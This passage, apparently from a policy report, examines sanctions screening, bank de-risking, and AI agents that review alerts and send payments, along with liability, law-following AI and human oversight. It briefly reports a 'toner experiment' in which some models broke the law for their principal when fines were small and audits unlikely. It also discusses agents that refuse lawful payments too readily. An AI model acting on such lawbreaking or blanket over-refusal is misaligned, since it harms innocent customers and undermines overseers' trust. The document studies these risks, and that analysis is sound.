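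Uncertainty about review time changes the cost rule's clearing threshold far less than doubt about the penalty for a miss, which changed it from about 1 in 3,400 to 3 percent. If a reviewer costs $45 an hour, reviews of 20 to 60 minutes cost $15 to $45 each. With the earlier values for the other costs, the agent should then clear an alert when the chance of a true match is below a threshold between 1 in 12,000 and 1 in 4,000. Reviewing all 2,019 of the invented bank's alerts would cost between about $30,000 and $91,000.

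Language models can reduce false alerts by matching names better, but European lawmakers found a way to avoid many of them without better matching. In its *Payments* announcement in October 2022, the European Commission proposed that each payment firm check its own customers against EU sanctions lists at least daily and stop screening every instant payment. A customer whose name resembled one on a list would then trigger an alert during the customer check, when the firm had time to resolve it, instead of whenever somebody sent money. The Commission expected this to end false rejections of instant payments if firms implemented it properly. It also expected the savings to exceed the cost of the other new duties in the proposal. The EU adopted this approach in 2024.

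The arrangement works because each firm can rely on the others to have checked their customers. An American payment company cannot rely on a Cypriot bank this way, because OFAC would hold the American company liable if the bank missed a blocked person. The European solution also covers only EU lists, so it does not remove the need to check for people OFAC has blocked.

### Banks that lose their banks

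While a false alert harms one customer at a time, de-risking cuts off whole groups, often before anyone has examined a particular payment. Much of the evidence on de-risking concerns correspondent banks, which hold accounts for foreign banks and make payments on their behalf. A small bank in Armenia, for example, usually needs a correspondent to send dollars abroad.

The World Bank published a survey of correspondent banking relationships in 2015. According to TXF's *Why are banks withdrawing from correspondent banking*, the survey covered 110 banking authorities, 20 large banks and 170 local and regional banks. About half the authorities, slightly more of the local banks and 75 percent of the large international banks saw a decline in these relationships. More than 80 percent of respondents in Europe and Central Asia reported a moderate or significant decline, compared with 66 percent of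 banks in Latin America and the Caribbean and 51 percent in Africa. The decline affected cheque clearing, settlement and trade finance most.

These percentages are shares of respondents who noticed a decline, so they do not measure how many relationships ended. A bank that lost two of its 200 correspondents would answer yes, as would a bank that lost its only one. Closed relationships may also have been little used. The survey shows that withdrawal was widespread, but not how many customers lost access to payments or why.

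The US government reviewed the problem in 2023, after Congress required a strategy on it in the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020. Officials consulted more than three dozen charities, financial institutions, regulators and others, according to the U.S. Treasury (2023). Davis Polk's *Treasury Department publishes its first de-risking strategy* lists the three groups the strategy found to be most affected:

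- small and medium-sized money service businesses, such as firms that send migrants' earnings home
- charities that work in high-risk countries
- foreign banks that send few payments through their correspondents

The number of de-risking cases depends on how the term is defined. Just Security's *Treasury is Taking a More Proactive Approach to Bank De-Risking* notes that the Treasury defined it more narrowly than Congress had. The statute covers a bank that restricts its relationship with a single customer instead of managing the risk, while the Treasury's strategy addresses banks that indiscriminately drop broad categories of customers. If a bank closed one charity's account after a weak name match, the closure could count under the statute but not under the Treasury's definition.

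In August 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on "fair banking", aimed mainly at banks that turn customers away because of their politics, religion or lawful line of business. It directed regulators to stop using reputational risk as a ground for supervision and called for banks to assess customers individually and objectively. The order did not change strict liability for sanctions violations, so a bank that drops a remittance firm as a customer because it fears failing to spot a blocked person still has the same reason to do so.

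### Profitability and enforcement as causes

In its de-risking strategy, the Treasury concluded that profitability is the main factor in banks' decisions to de-risk. This does not show that sanctions and money-laundering rules matter little, because, as Davis Polk explains, the strategy includes in "profitability" the cost of the compliance procedures a customer's risks require. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Report Offers Weak Insight on Causation* (2023) criticises the strategy's explanation of why banks de-risk.

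Suppose a remittance firm pays its bank $40,000 a year in fees. The account costs the bank $25,000 to run and $10,000 to check for financial crime, so the bank earns $5,000. A regulator then fines a competitor, and the bank doubles its spending on checks to $20,000. It now loses $5,000 a year and closes the account. If a researcher asks why, the bank can truthfully answer that the account was unprofitable, although it would have kept the account if the regulator had not fined the competitor.

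At another bank, the fees from a similar customer fall to $30,000 because people are sending less money. That account also starts losing $5,000 a year, and the bank closes it for the same stated reason, although enforcement had nothing to do with the change. Researchers cannot distinguish the two cases using a survey that records only the banks' answers, or a consultation with three dozen organisations.

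Researchers can separate them by finding a change in enforcement that affected some banks and not others. *How the withdrawal of global correspondent banks hurts Emerging Europe* uses one such change, an unexpected shift in how the American regulator enforced financial-crime law. It compares trade, industry by industry, between countries that lost many correspondent relationships and countries that kept theirs. Exports suffered considerably where correspondents withdrew, and the effect was stronger for trade with more distant partners. In an accompanying survey, 93 local banks reported growing difficulty with cross-border payments.

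This kind of comparison subtracts whatever would have happened anyway. Suppose exports fall from $100 million to $78 million in the affected group and from $100 million to $95 million in the other. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

(78 − 100) − (95 − 100) = −$17 million.

The estimate is right only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the withdrawal. Correspondent banks might have left countries whose economies were already weakening, and part of the $17 million would then be unrelated to banking.

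Borchert, De Haas and colleagues (2023) reduced this problem in *Broken Relationships* by studying individual exporters. They used proprietary records of relationships that correspondent banks ended because of stricter enforcement of financial-crime rules. When a local bank lost its correspondents, some of its corporate borrowers stopped exporting and others exported less. These firms replaced only part of the lost business with sales at home, so their total revenue and employment fell.

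A later version of *Broken Relationships* finds that small and medium-sized firms suffered most and that some firms closed. It also finds that total exports of a given product were lower from the more exposed countries, so unaffected competitors in the same country did not simply take over the lost orders.

Comparing exporters is more convincing than comparing countries, because a national recession affects every bank's clients. But correspondents may have dropped the worst-run banks, whose borrowers would have struggled anyway. The studies also cannot separate the effect of sanctions from that of money-laundering rules, so they don't show that sanctions caused the entire loss of exports.

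Trade data also cannot show whether a bank was right to leave. If a bank refused the payment to the importer's Cypriot supplier, the supplier would lose a sale, and exports would fall by the same amount whether the owner was the listed man or his innocent namesake. Some of the banks that lost correspondents may have had poor controls or clients who laundered money. The studies give good reason to think that stricter enforcement caused correspondents to withdraw and that exporters lost business as a result. Researchers would have to investigate the customers themselves to find out how much of that loss was needless.

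### Whether overcompliance helps sanctions work

Refusing lawful business could still serve the purpose of sanctions. A blocked person can evade them through a single careless bank, and he can tell from a fixed ownership threshold how many shares to sell. If banks also avoid companies in which he owns 49 percent, selling down to that level gains him little. The government cannot examine every payment, so banks that refuse business for fear of penalties add to the pressure on him at almost no public expense. OFAC encourages some of these refusals by advising caution with companies that a blocked person controls but doesn't majority-own.

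This argument is persuasive for companies with a documented link to a blocked person, but much weaker for people who merely resemble one. Refusing to sell Ramirez a car put no pressure on either of the listed men. A wealthy target may also be better than a small charity at getting around a cautious bank. The oligarchs in OFAC's 2025 cases had trusts, relatives and professional fiduciaries acting for them, while a family that depends on money from abroad may have only one remittance firm nearby.

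Overcompliance can also push legitimate organisations into using cash. Just Security describes some that have to settle transactions with suitcases full of it once banks turn them away. A bank transfer leaves names, dates and amounts that investigators can examine later. Cash leaves much less of a record, so a refusal intended to keep money from terrorists can make it harder to find out who received it.

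Banks may stay away even after a government lifts sanctions, which makes the promise of relief a weaker incentive for concessions. In June 2025, President Trump ended the American sanctions programme on Syria but kept sanctions on the former president, Bashar al-Assad, and his associates. Banks didn't have to return, and any that did still had to check whether Assad's associates secretly owned part of a Syrian company, in a country with few reliable records. If many banks decide that the business isn't worth the checks, ordinary Syrians stay cut off from international banking and other sanctioned governments learn that concessions bring little benefit.

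Banks that overcomply also override government decisions. OFAC licenses transactions such as humanitarian aid because it wants them to happen despite sanctions, so a bank that refuses a licensed payment to a hospital may be reducing its own risk but is not carrying out American policy.

### If agents make refusal cheap, fast and uniform

A firm that turns a customer away normally has to write a letter and answer complaints. An AI agent could do this for almost nothing. Under the earlier cost rule, if the bank's loss per wrongful block falls from $200 to $20, its blocking threshold falls from 0.84 percent to 0.01 percent, even though the customer loses as much as before.

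Agents also make investigating an alert less work, so they could reduce refusals instead. An agent that compared Ramirez's birth year with those of the two listed men would have cleared him before the salesman had read the alert. Many instant payments were refused only because nobody could check the alert in time, and an agent could check those too. More payments will go through if the agent looks for evidence that would clear the customer, but an agent that only applies a threshold to a name-match score will refuse people before they can object.

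The greatest change from using AI agents may be that different banks make the same mistakes. Suppose ten banks each have a 20 percent chance of wrongly refusing a particular innocent applicant. If they decide independently, the chance that the applicant can't open an account at any of them is about 1 in 10 million. If all ten use the same agent with the same data and instructions, it is 1 in 5. The average bank refuses just as many innocent people in both cases, so no bank could detect the difference from its own error rate.

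TransUnion's alerts were an early example of one error repeating across businesses, since any business that bought the product could receive the same crude name match for a consumer. People could still respond to an alert differently. Ramirez's wife was able to buy the car, and another salesman might have checked the birth dates. Agents built on one model would be less likely to differ. If that model's information on Syria sanctions predated June 2025, every bank using it might refuse lawful Syrian payments for the same outdated reason.

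A shared system also lets banks correct an error everywhere at once, but only if someone discovers it. TransUnion left the alert out of the report it sent to Ramirez, and he learned of it because a salesman told him. Where the law allows, an agent that refuses a payment should tell the person which listed name caused the refusal and what evidence would resolve it. When a customer proves a mistake, banks that share an agent could share the result and the evidence, so that each bank can check it. Regulators would need to test the banks together by sending the same innocent applicants to all of them and counting how many every bank refuses.

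## Agents in use: division of work, human review and liability

American bank examiners now ask about AI in every routine examination, and sanctions screening is one of the uses they ask about. Tolomia (2026) takes this from a Reuters report based on three people with knowledge of the matter. In mid-2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Reserve were still mostly collecting facts and had not ordered banks to adopt particular practices. The examiners' interest suggests that banks use AI for sanctions screening, but it doesn't show how many let an agent close an alert or send a payment without a human.

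### Agents that review alerts

Huyut cites three studies of language models in firms' own customer checks. One model reads identity documents, one handles watchlist alerts and one matches names. All three studies used private data, so outsiders cannot repeat the measurements. Vendors' advertised figures are unaudited and are even weaker evidence.

Firms divide the work between agents and people in different ways. TikTok Pay's experimental agent asked an expert when its confidence was low, which happened in about a quarter of cases. This method fails when the agent is confidently wrong. OpenSanctions runs two models and calls in a human when they disagree, so it misses errors that both models make. A bank can also limit what the agent can do, for example by letting it clear or escalate alerts but never freeze money.

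Local law can restrict the choice of model. Turkish banks must keep their main information systems in Turkey and may send personal data abroad only under strict conditions, so Huyut tested open models on a Turkish service. The models were fast enough for ordinary alerts. Depending on the model, the median answer took 1.4 to 9.4 seconds with twelve requests running at once, so the invented bank's 2,019 alerts would take very roughly 4 to 26 minutes. The slower models could still be too slow for euro instant payments, which must arrive within ten seconds.

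An agent can also fail to answer. In Huyut's pilot, the model glm-5.3 returned a usable decision for only 59 percent of 150 alerts, because its hidden reasoning used up the space allowed for its output. Huyut dropped that model and counted every unusable answer as an escalation. A payment agent needs the same default and should not send the money if the check returns nothing.

### Agents that pay

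*So Your AI Agent Sent Stablecoin to an Iranian Wallet* (Enzer, Fletcher and colleagues, 2026), by lawyers at the firm Cahill Gordon & Reindel, describes digital wallets that already let an agent hold, spend and trade stablecoins within limits set by the wallet's owner. Stablecoins are digital tokens designed to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar. Several new standards support such payments, including Coinbase's x402, the Agent Payments Protocol and Google's Universal Commerce Protocol. The lawyers urge firms to build controls "before the first enforcement action", but give no figures for how much agents spend this way.

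The paper's title refers to a real listing. Tether, which issues the stablecoin USDT, and American law enforcement froze about $344 million in two wallets linked to the Central Bank of Iran. OFAC then added the wallets' addresses to the SDN List. A program can match a payee's address against the listed ones exactly, without the spelling problems that names cause. But an address's absence from the list is weak evidence that its owner isn't sanctioned, because a sanctioned person can easily create a new one. Analytics companies such as Chainalysis and TRM Labs therefore try to work out which unlisted wallets belong to sanctioned persons.

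A payer cannot simply recall a stablecoin payment once it has settled, so sanctions screening has to happen before then. Enzer and colleagues recommend screening when the user delegates authority to the agent, when software applies the user's payment policy, and when the wallet signs the transaction. The last check matters most if the user pressures the agent, because the signing software can block the payment even if the agent has approved it.

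### Who answers for a violation

An AI agent cannot pay a fine, so OFAC has to look for a person or company behind it. Agency law, which governs people who act for others, traditionally requires the agent to consent to the role. Enzer and colleagues consider it an open question whether software can do so. They expect enforcers to concentrate on three other matters:

- **Control:** who funded the wallet, set the agent's permissions, controlled the signing and could have stopped the payment.
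- **Knowledge:** who had, or could have had, data about the wallet, the customer's identity and location, or the screening results.
- **Benefit:** who gained from the payment or from using the agent.

*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) similarly treats AI agents as software. It uses agency law as a guide to the harms firms should prevent, but advises against applying that law directly to the agents.

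The three tests lead Enzer and colleagues to expect different levels of exposure for each participant.

| Participant | What exposes it |
|---|---|
| Deployer (the agent's user) | Funding the wallet, setting the agent's goals or spending limits, or benefiting from the payment |
| Wallet provider | Holding the funds or signing for them, applying payment policies, or failing to screen |
| Stablecoin issuer | Having the power to freeze, destroy or blacklist tokens |
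| Protocol operator | Keeping control over transactions and being able to prevent them |

Suppose the Ohio importer's own agent pays the Cypriot company in stablecoins, and the company turns out to be blocked. The importer would be the first to face liability, since it funded the wallet, chose the goal and wanted the furniture. The wallet provider could also be liable if it signed the payment without screening the payee. The operator of the payment protocol faces less risk if nobody can change or control the code. The company that developed the AI model is not among the four participants, and the test of control would weigh against holding it liable if it had no power over the wallet.

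These tests are a forecast by practising lawyers, and OFAC has not adopted them. They also have to be consistent with strict liability, under which a firm can be liable for a violation it did not know about. Knowledge mainly affects whether OFAC brings a case and how large a penalty it seeks, but it can also turn a civil matter into a criminal one. Enzer and colleagues warn that a deployer could face prosecution for wilful blindness if it knows its agent deals with poorly checked counterparties and deliberately avoids screening them.

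The lawyers also suggest that platforms use contracts to allocate the risk. If the wallet provider promises to cover the importer's losses, the importer may recover the cost of a penalty from the provider. OFAC is not a party to that contract and can still penalise the importer.

### Agents built to obey the law

Liability gives people a reason to control their agents. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose also imposing legal duties on the agents themselves. Developers would have to design agents that refuse illegal orders and do not use illegal means to carry out legal ones. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critical evaluation of the proposal, traces it to the principle that human agents must obey the law whatever their principals want.

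O'Keefe and colleagues worry about the alternative, an "AI henchman" that breaks the law for its principal whenever it expects to get away with it. In the toner experiment, some models did something close to this when the fine was small and an audit unlikely. An agent that refuses to pay a listed person, even on a manager's orders, would be safer for the firm as well as the public.

The proposal fits sanctions less well in other respects. The case for it is strongest in government work, where legal immunity often protects officials from lawsuits, whereas private firms already face strict liability for sanctions violations. O'Keefe and colleagues are unsure whether to require law-following agents outside high-stakes settings such as government, and they consider foundational criminal and constitutional law more important than niche rules. Knowingly paying a blocked person is a crime, but whether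 a nephew's trust is blocked is a very niche question.

Refusing a payment can also be unlawful, because returning a blocked person's money is itself a violation. An agent that follows sanctions law would have to determine when to freeze the money and report it.

O'Keefe and colleagues consider letting an agent rely on its own reading of unclear law, but fear that it would act on unorthodox conclusions. They find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would decide. Few sanctions cases reach a court, however, so the agent would have few rulings to base a prediction on. They also would not let an agent count on hiding evidence or bribing a judge, since neither makes conduct legal. By the same reasoning, a sanctions agent should estimate the chance that OFAC or a court would find a blocked interest in a payment if it knew all the facts. It should ignore the chance that OFAC never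 hears of the payment, because that doesn't affect whether the payment is legal.

Some prediction of illegality will nearly always remain, and O'Keefe and colleagues accept that agents should probably be able to take some legal risk. An agent that tolerated none would stop every family trust. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report related objections from more than forty scholars:

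- Automatic compliance resembles perfect enforcement, which people often dislike even for laws they support. Rules that officials rarely enforce could suddenly affect everyone.
- An agent might learn to refuse people because of a trait that stands in for a protected one. In sanctions screening, an Arabic or Russian name could easily do this.
- Agents can refuse too much as well as too little, and how developers handle the balance may decide whether the public accepts such agents.
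- Placing duties on agents could draw attention away from the companies that develop them.

Civil sanctions liability is strict, so nobody has to establish a model's intent. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that laws based on intent are hard to apply to AI systems, but in sanctions law this difficulty arises only in criminal cases.

### What the rules require of human reviewers

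American supervisors have no binding standard for how people should oversee such agents. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with two other agencies, replaced the general guidance of 2011 and a 2021 statement on anti-money-laundering models. It excludes simple deterministic rules, and it excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. The guidance can therefore cover a statistical program that ranks alerts, but not a date rule or an agent that closes alerts. Supervisors will not criticize banks merely for ignoring the guidance, but they can still act against violations of law and unsafe practices. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a companion bulletin, announced that the agencies would ask for information about banks' use of agentic AI.

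A later OCC (2026) framework for examiners does cover generative and agentic systems, which the OCC calls "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. Its main principle is that controls could tighten as the consequences of an agent's failure grow. The OCC explains that a simple agent authorized to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. An agent that writes summaries for a sanctions investigator would therefore need less supervision than one that releases payments. But the framework mostly describes what banks "may" or "could" do.

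*State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79 percent of American banks, and that in September 2026 their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examining AI. The following month, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks. Banks should therefore expect more demanding questions than they faced in June.

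The European Union has gone further. Its anti-money-laundering law, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624*, applies from 10 July 2027. Under paragraph 5 of *Article 76 Processing of personal data* (European Union, 2024), banks and other regulated firms may use AI to make decisions about customers on three conditions:

1. The system uses only data that the firm obtained under the regulation's chapter on customer checks.
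2. Decisions to accept, refuse or keep a customer, to carry out or refuse an occasional transaction, or to change the level of checks are "subject to meaningful human intervention".
3. The customer can get an explanation and challenge the decision, except in relation to a report of suspicions to the authorities.

The article does not define "meaningful". It also does not clearly cover an agent that stops a single payment by an established customer, because an occasional transaction is one outside a continuing relationship. It is not obvious that clearing an alert counts as a decision to keep the customer. Huyut notes that if it does, an agent that saves work by sending fewer alerts to people also removes people from those decisions.

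### Checking the cleared alerts

Huyut's advice to sample cleared alerts is right for catching the agent's misses, because a listed person whom the agent has cleared will pass unless somebody reopens the file. But sampling may not satisfy the European rule, because it leaves most clearances without any human involvement. If the law requires a person to consider each clearance, the bank saves little by using an agent.

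Random samples also find few misses. Suppose an agent clears 2,000 alerts a week, and one of them belongs to a blocked person. A supervisor who reopens 200 at random has a 10 percent chance of finding that person. At that rate, the bank would have to reopen about 6,000 cleared alerts for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one miss.

The bank can learn more by planting test customers with listed persons' details in the queue. If it plants 300 and the agent escalates them all, the bank can be 95 percent confident that the agent misses fewer than about 1 percent of such cases. Planted cases contain only the disguises that the testers thought of, so the bank still needs the random sample to find new ones. It should also focus some of the sample on known weaknesses, such as names that gemma wrongly classified as different.

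A bank should check some customers who raised no alert as well as reviewing cleared alerts, because the name search in Huyut's study missed several times as many listed persons as any model did. If an agent can refuse or freeze payments, people need to sample those decisions too, or nobody will notice when it stops innocent customers.

### Reviewers who simply approve

A person can sign off on a clearance without reviewing it. Sanctions alerts encourage what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it, because a reviewer who approves every clearance will almost always be right. A reviewer who spends 15 seconds on each clearance can get through about 2,000 in a working day, but only about 24 at 20 minutes each.

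Human review can fail even without AI, as when analysts at Bank of America and American Express closed genuine alerts. These cases do not show whether an agent's recommendation makes such mistakes more common. It could when the agent gives a sound assessment but makes the wrong decision, as qwen did in most of its misses.

A bank could test whether seeing the agent's recommendation makes its own staff miss errors. It would give reviewers planted cases in which the agent had wrongly cleared a listed person, and show the recommendation to only half of the reviewers. If reviewers caught 18 of 20 errors without the recommendation and 8 of 20 with it, the bank should make them record their own view before they see the agent's.

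The April guidance's standard of "effective challenge" is useful here, although the guidance does not apply to agents. It describes effective challenge as critical analysis by people with enough expertise, independence and influence to change the outcome. To meet that standard, a person reviewing alerts would need to see the original evidence, have time to read it and be able to overrule the agent without a penalty for slowing the queue.

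### One payment from start to finish

Suppose the importer's $48,000 has reached the payment company, and the agent there must decide whether to send it on to Cyprus.

**Code computes what is definite.** Ordinary code confirms that the sanctions file contains OFAC's latest additions, then searches it for every name connected with the payment, including directors, signatories and the banks along the route. PYMNTS's *OFAC Warning Shows CFOs Sanctions Risk Can Hide in the Payment Route* (2026) explains that a payment to a supplier with no sanctions problem can still fail because of a bank several steps away. The code then runs the ownership calculation twice, once assuming that the holding company's shareholder is the listed man and once assuming that he only shares the name. Only the first run marks the trading company as blocked.

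The agent holds the payment and looks for the shareholder's date of birth. Getting it from the Cypriot ownership register may take 12 working days. If the shareholder is the listed man, the money may have been blocked since it arrived, and the payment company must report blocked property within 10 business days. The agent should therefore ask the supplier at once for a certified copy of the shareholder's passport and a dated share register. It should also ask the payment company's staff and the importer whether anyone has dealt with the shareholder or with people acting for him.

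**Record what stays unknown.** The file might look like this on the first day:

| Question | Answer so far | Source or next step |
|---|---|---|
| Is the trading company listed? | No | Today's SDN List |
| Who owns most of it? | The holding company | Company register |
| Who owns the holding company? | A man with a listed man's name | Company register |
| Is he the listed man? | Unknown | Passport requested |
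| Did a listed man own it earlier? | Unknown | Older filings requested |
| Where was the furniture made? | Cyprus, according to the invoice | Not verified |

When the agent escalates a payment, it should ask the investigator a specific question, here whether the holding company's shareholder is the man on the SDN List, and attach the evidence. A note saying only "Please review" would make the investigator start again. If the dates of birth conflict and nothing else connects the two men, the investigator clears the payment. If the dates and other details match, the company freezes the money and reports it. If the supplier does not reply, the lack of a reply goes into the file as a possible red flag, and a person must decide by a fixed date so that the hold does not last indefinitely.

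The older filings might show that the listed man gave the holding company to this namesake, his cousin, two weeks before OFAC listed him. The shareholder's identity would then be clear, and a sanctions lawyer would need to assess whether the listed man kept an interest. OFAC will not confirm a match, but the lawyer can ask about its guidance or apply for a licence to make the payment. The company keeps the money in the meantime.

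As far as the law allows, the agent should tell the importer that the payment is on hold, which listed name caused the hold and which document would help. An American bank is not allowed to reveal that it has filed a suspicious activity report, so the agent should work from an approved text and leave harder questions to staff. A real sanctions target would also learn which document to forge, so there is reason to ask only for documents that the company can verify.

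Enzer and colleagues recommend a similar sequence, in which the agent pauses, inquires, documents its analysis and escalates some cases to a human. They warn that enforcers may treat the lack of such a procedure as evidence of poor controls. Researchers have tested some of the steps, but mostly outside sanctions work or on artificial data.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Compare dates of birth with code | Tested on Huyut's synthetic customers |
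| Judge names with a language model | Tested on the same customers, with some listed persons missed |
| Leave dates to code and names to a model | Proposed by Huyut |
| Find owners in company records | Tested in parts, without a full ownership calculation |
| Ask an expert when unsure | Tested on TikTok Pay's real alerts |
| Choose which missing fact to request | Tested on mathematics, logic and planning problems |
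| Give the reviewer a specific question | Tested only on AI agents, in the toner study |
| Record unknowns, seek a licence, inform the customer | Proposed |

### A safe harbour for honest mistakes

A firm could follow this procedure, still pay a blocked company and be liable. OFAC can reduce the penalty or close the case, but the firm cannot count on this when it decides. A safe harbour would promise a lower penalty, or none, for an honest mistake after a documented review. This would resemble Hamdani's idea of making intermediaries liable only for inadequate monitoring.

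Lower penalties for misses that got past a documented human review could help innocent customers. With the earlier costs, including $200,000 for a miss and $500 for a wrongful block, the cost rule for alerts has the firm block whenever the chance of a true match is above 2.3 percent. If OFAC cut the penalty by 90 percent for reviewed misses only, the firm would block only above about 19 percent. It would review alerts below that, except those with less than about a 1 in 6,600 chance of a true match, which it would clear without review. If OFAC instead cut every penalty by 90 percent, the firm would clear more alerts without review, up to a chance of 1 in 600.

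The same cut would weaken the firm's reason to review well. For an alert with a 1 percent chance of being genuine, lowering the reviewers' miss rate from 10 to 1 percent saves the firm $180 in expected penalties under the full penalty and $18 under the reduced one. A bank paying $50 a review for this improvement would stop once the penalty was reduced.

Firms could also qualify just by having the right documents. IPI Partners had a legal opinion, a clean screening report and two written assurances, yet a senior member of the firm had met the oligarch. An AI agent can produce a well-written file for every payment at almost no cost, so a detailed file would become poor evidence that a firm had checked carefully. Blocked persons would learn the procedure and arrange their affairs to pass it. OFAC would also have to investigate whether each mistake was honest, which it doesn't have to do to establish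 a violation under strict liability.

OFAC could meet some of these objections by attaching conditions to the reduction. It could deny the reduction if anyone at the firm held facts that contradicted the file, which would exclude both IPI and GVA. It could require prompt disclosure, which Enzer and colleagues want firms to prepare for because agents act quickly. It could also require good results on planted cases. The workshop report by O'Keefe and colleagues mentions a proposal to call an AI system unreasonable if it causes injury more often than the average for people and AI systems in the same activity. Nobody can observe the average miss rate in sanctions screening, but supervisors could give every bank the same planted customers and compare the results.

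The US International Emergency Economic Powers Act bars courts from holding anyone liable for acts done in good faith in reliance on it. A bank can invoke this protection when an innocent customer sues over frozen money, but OFAC can still penalise the bank for paying a blocked person by honest mistake. This gives banks another reason to block when in doubt. A safe harbour for documented payments would offset some of that incentive, and OFAC could limit it to firms that give customers whose transactions they stop a reason and a chance to reply.
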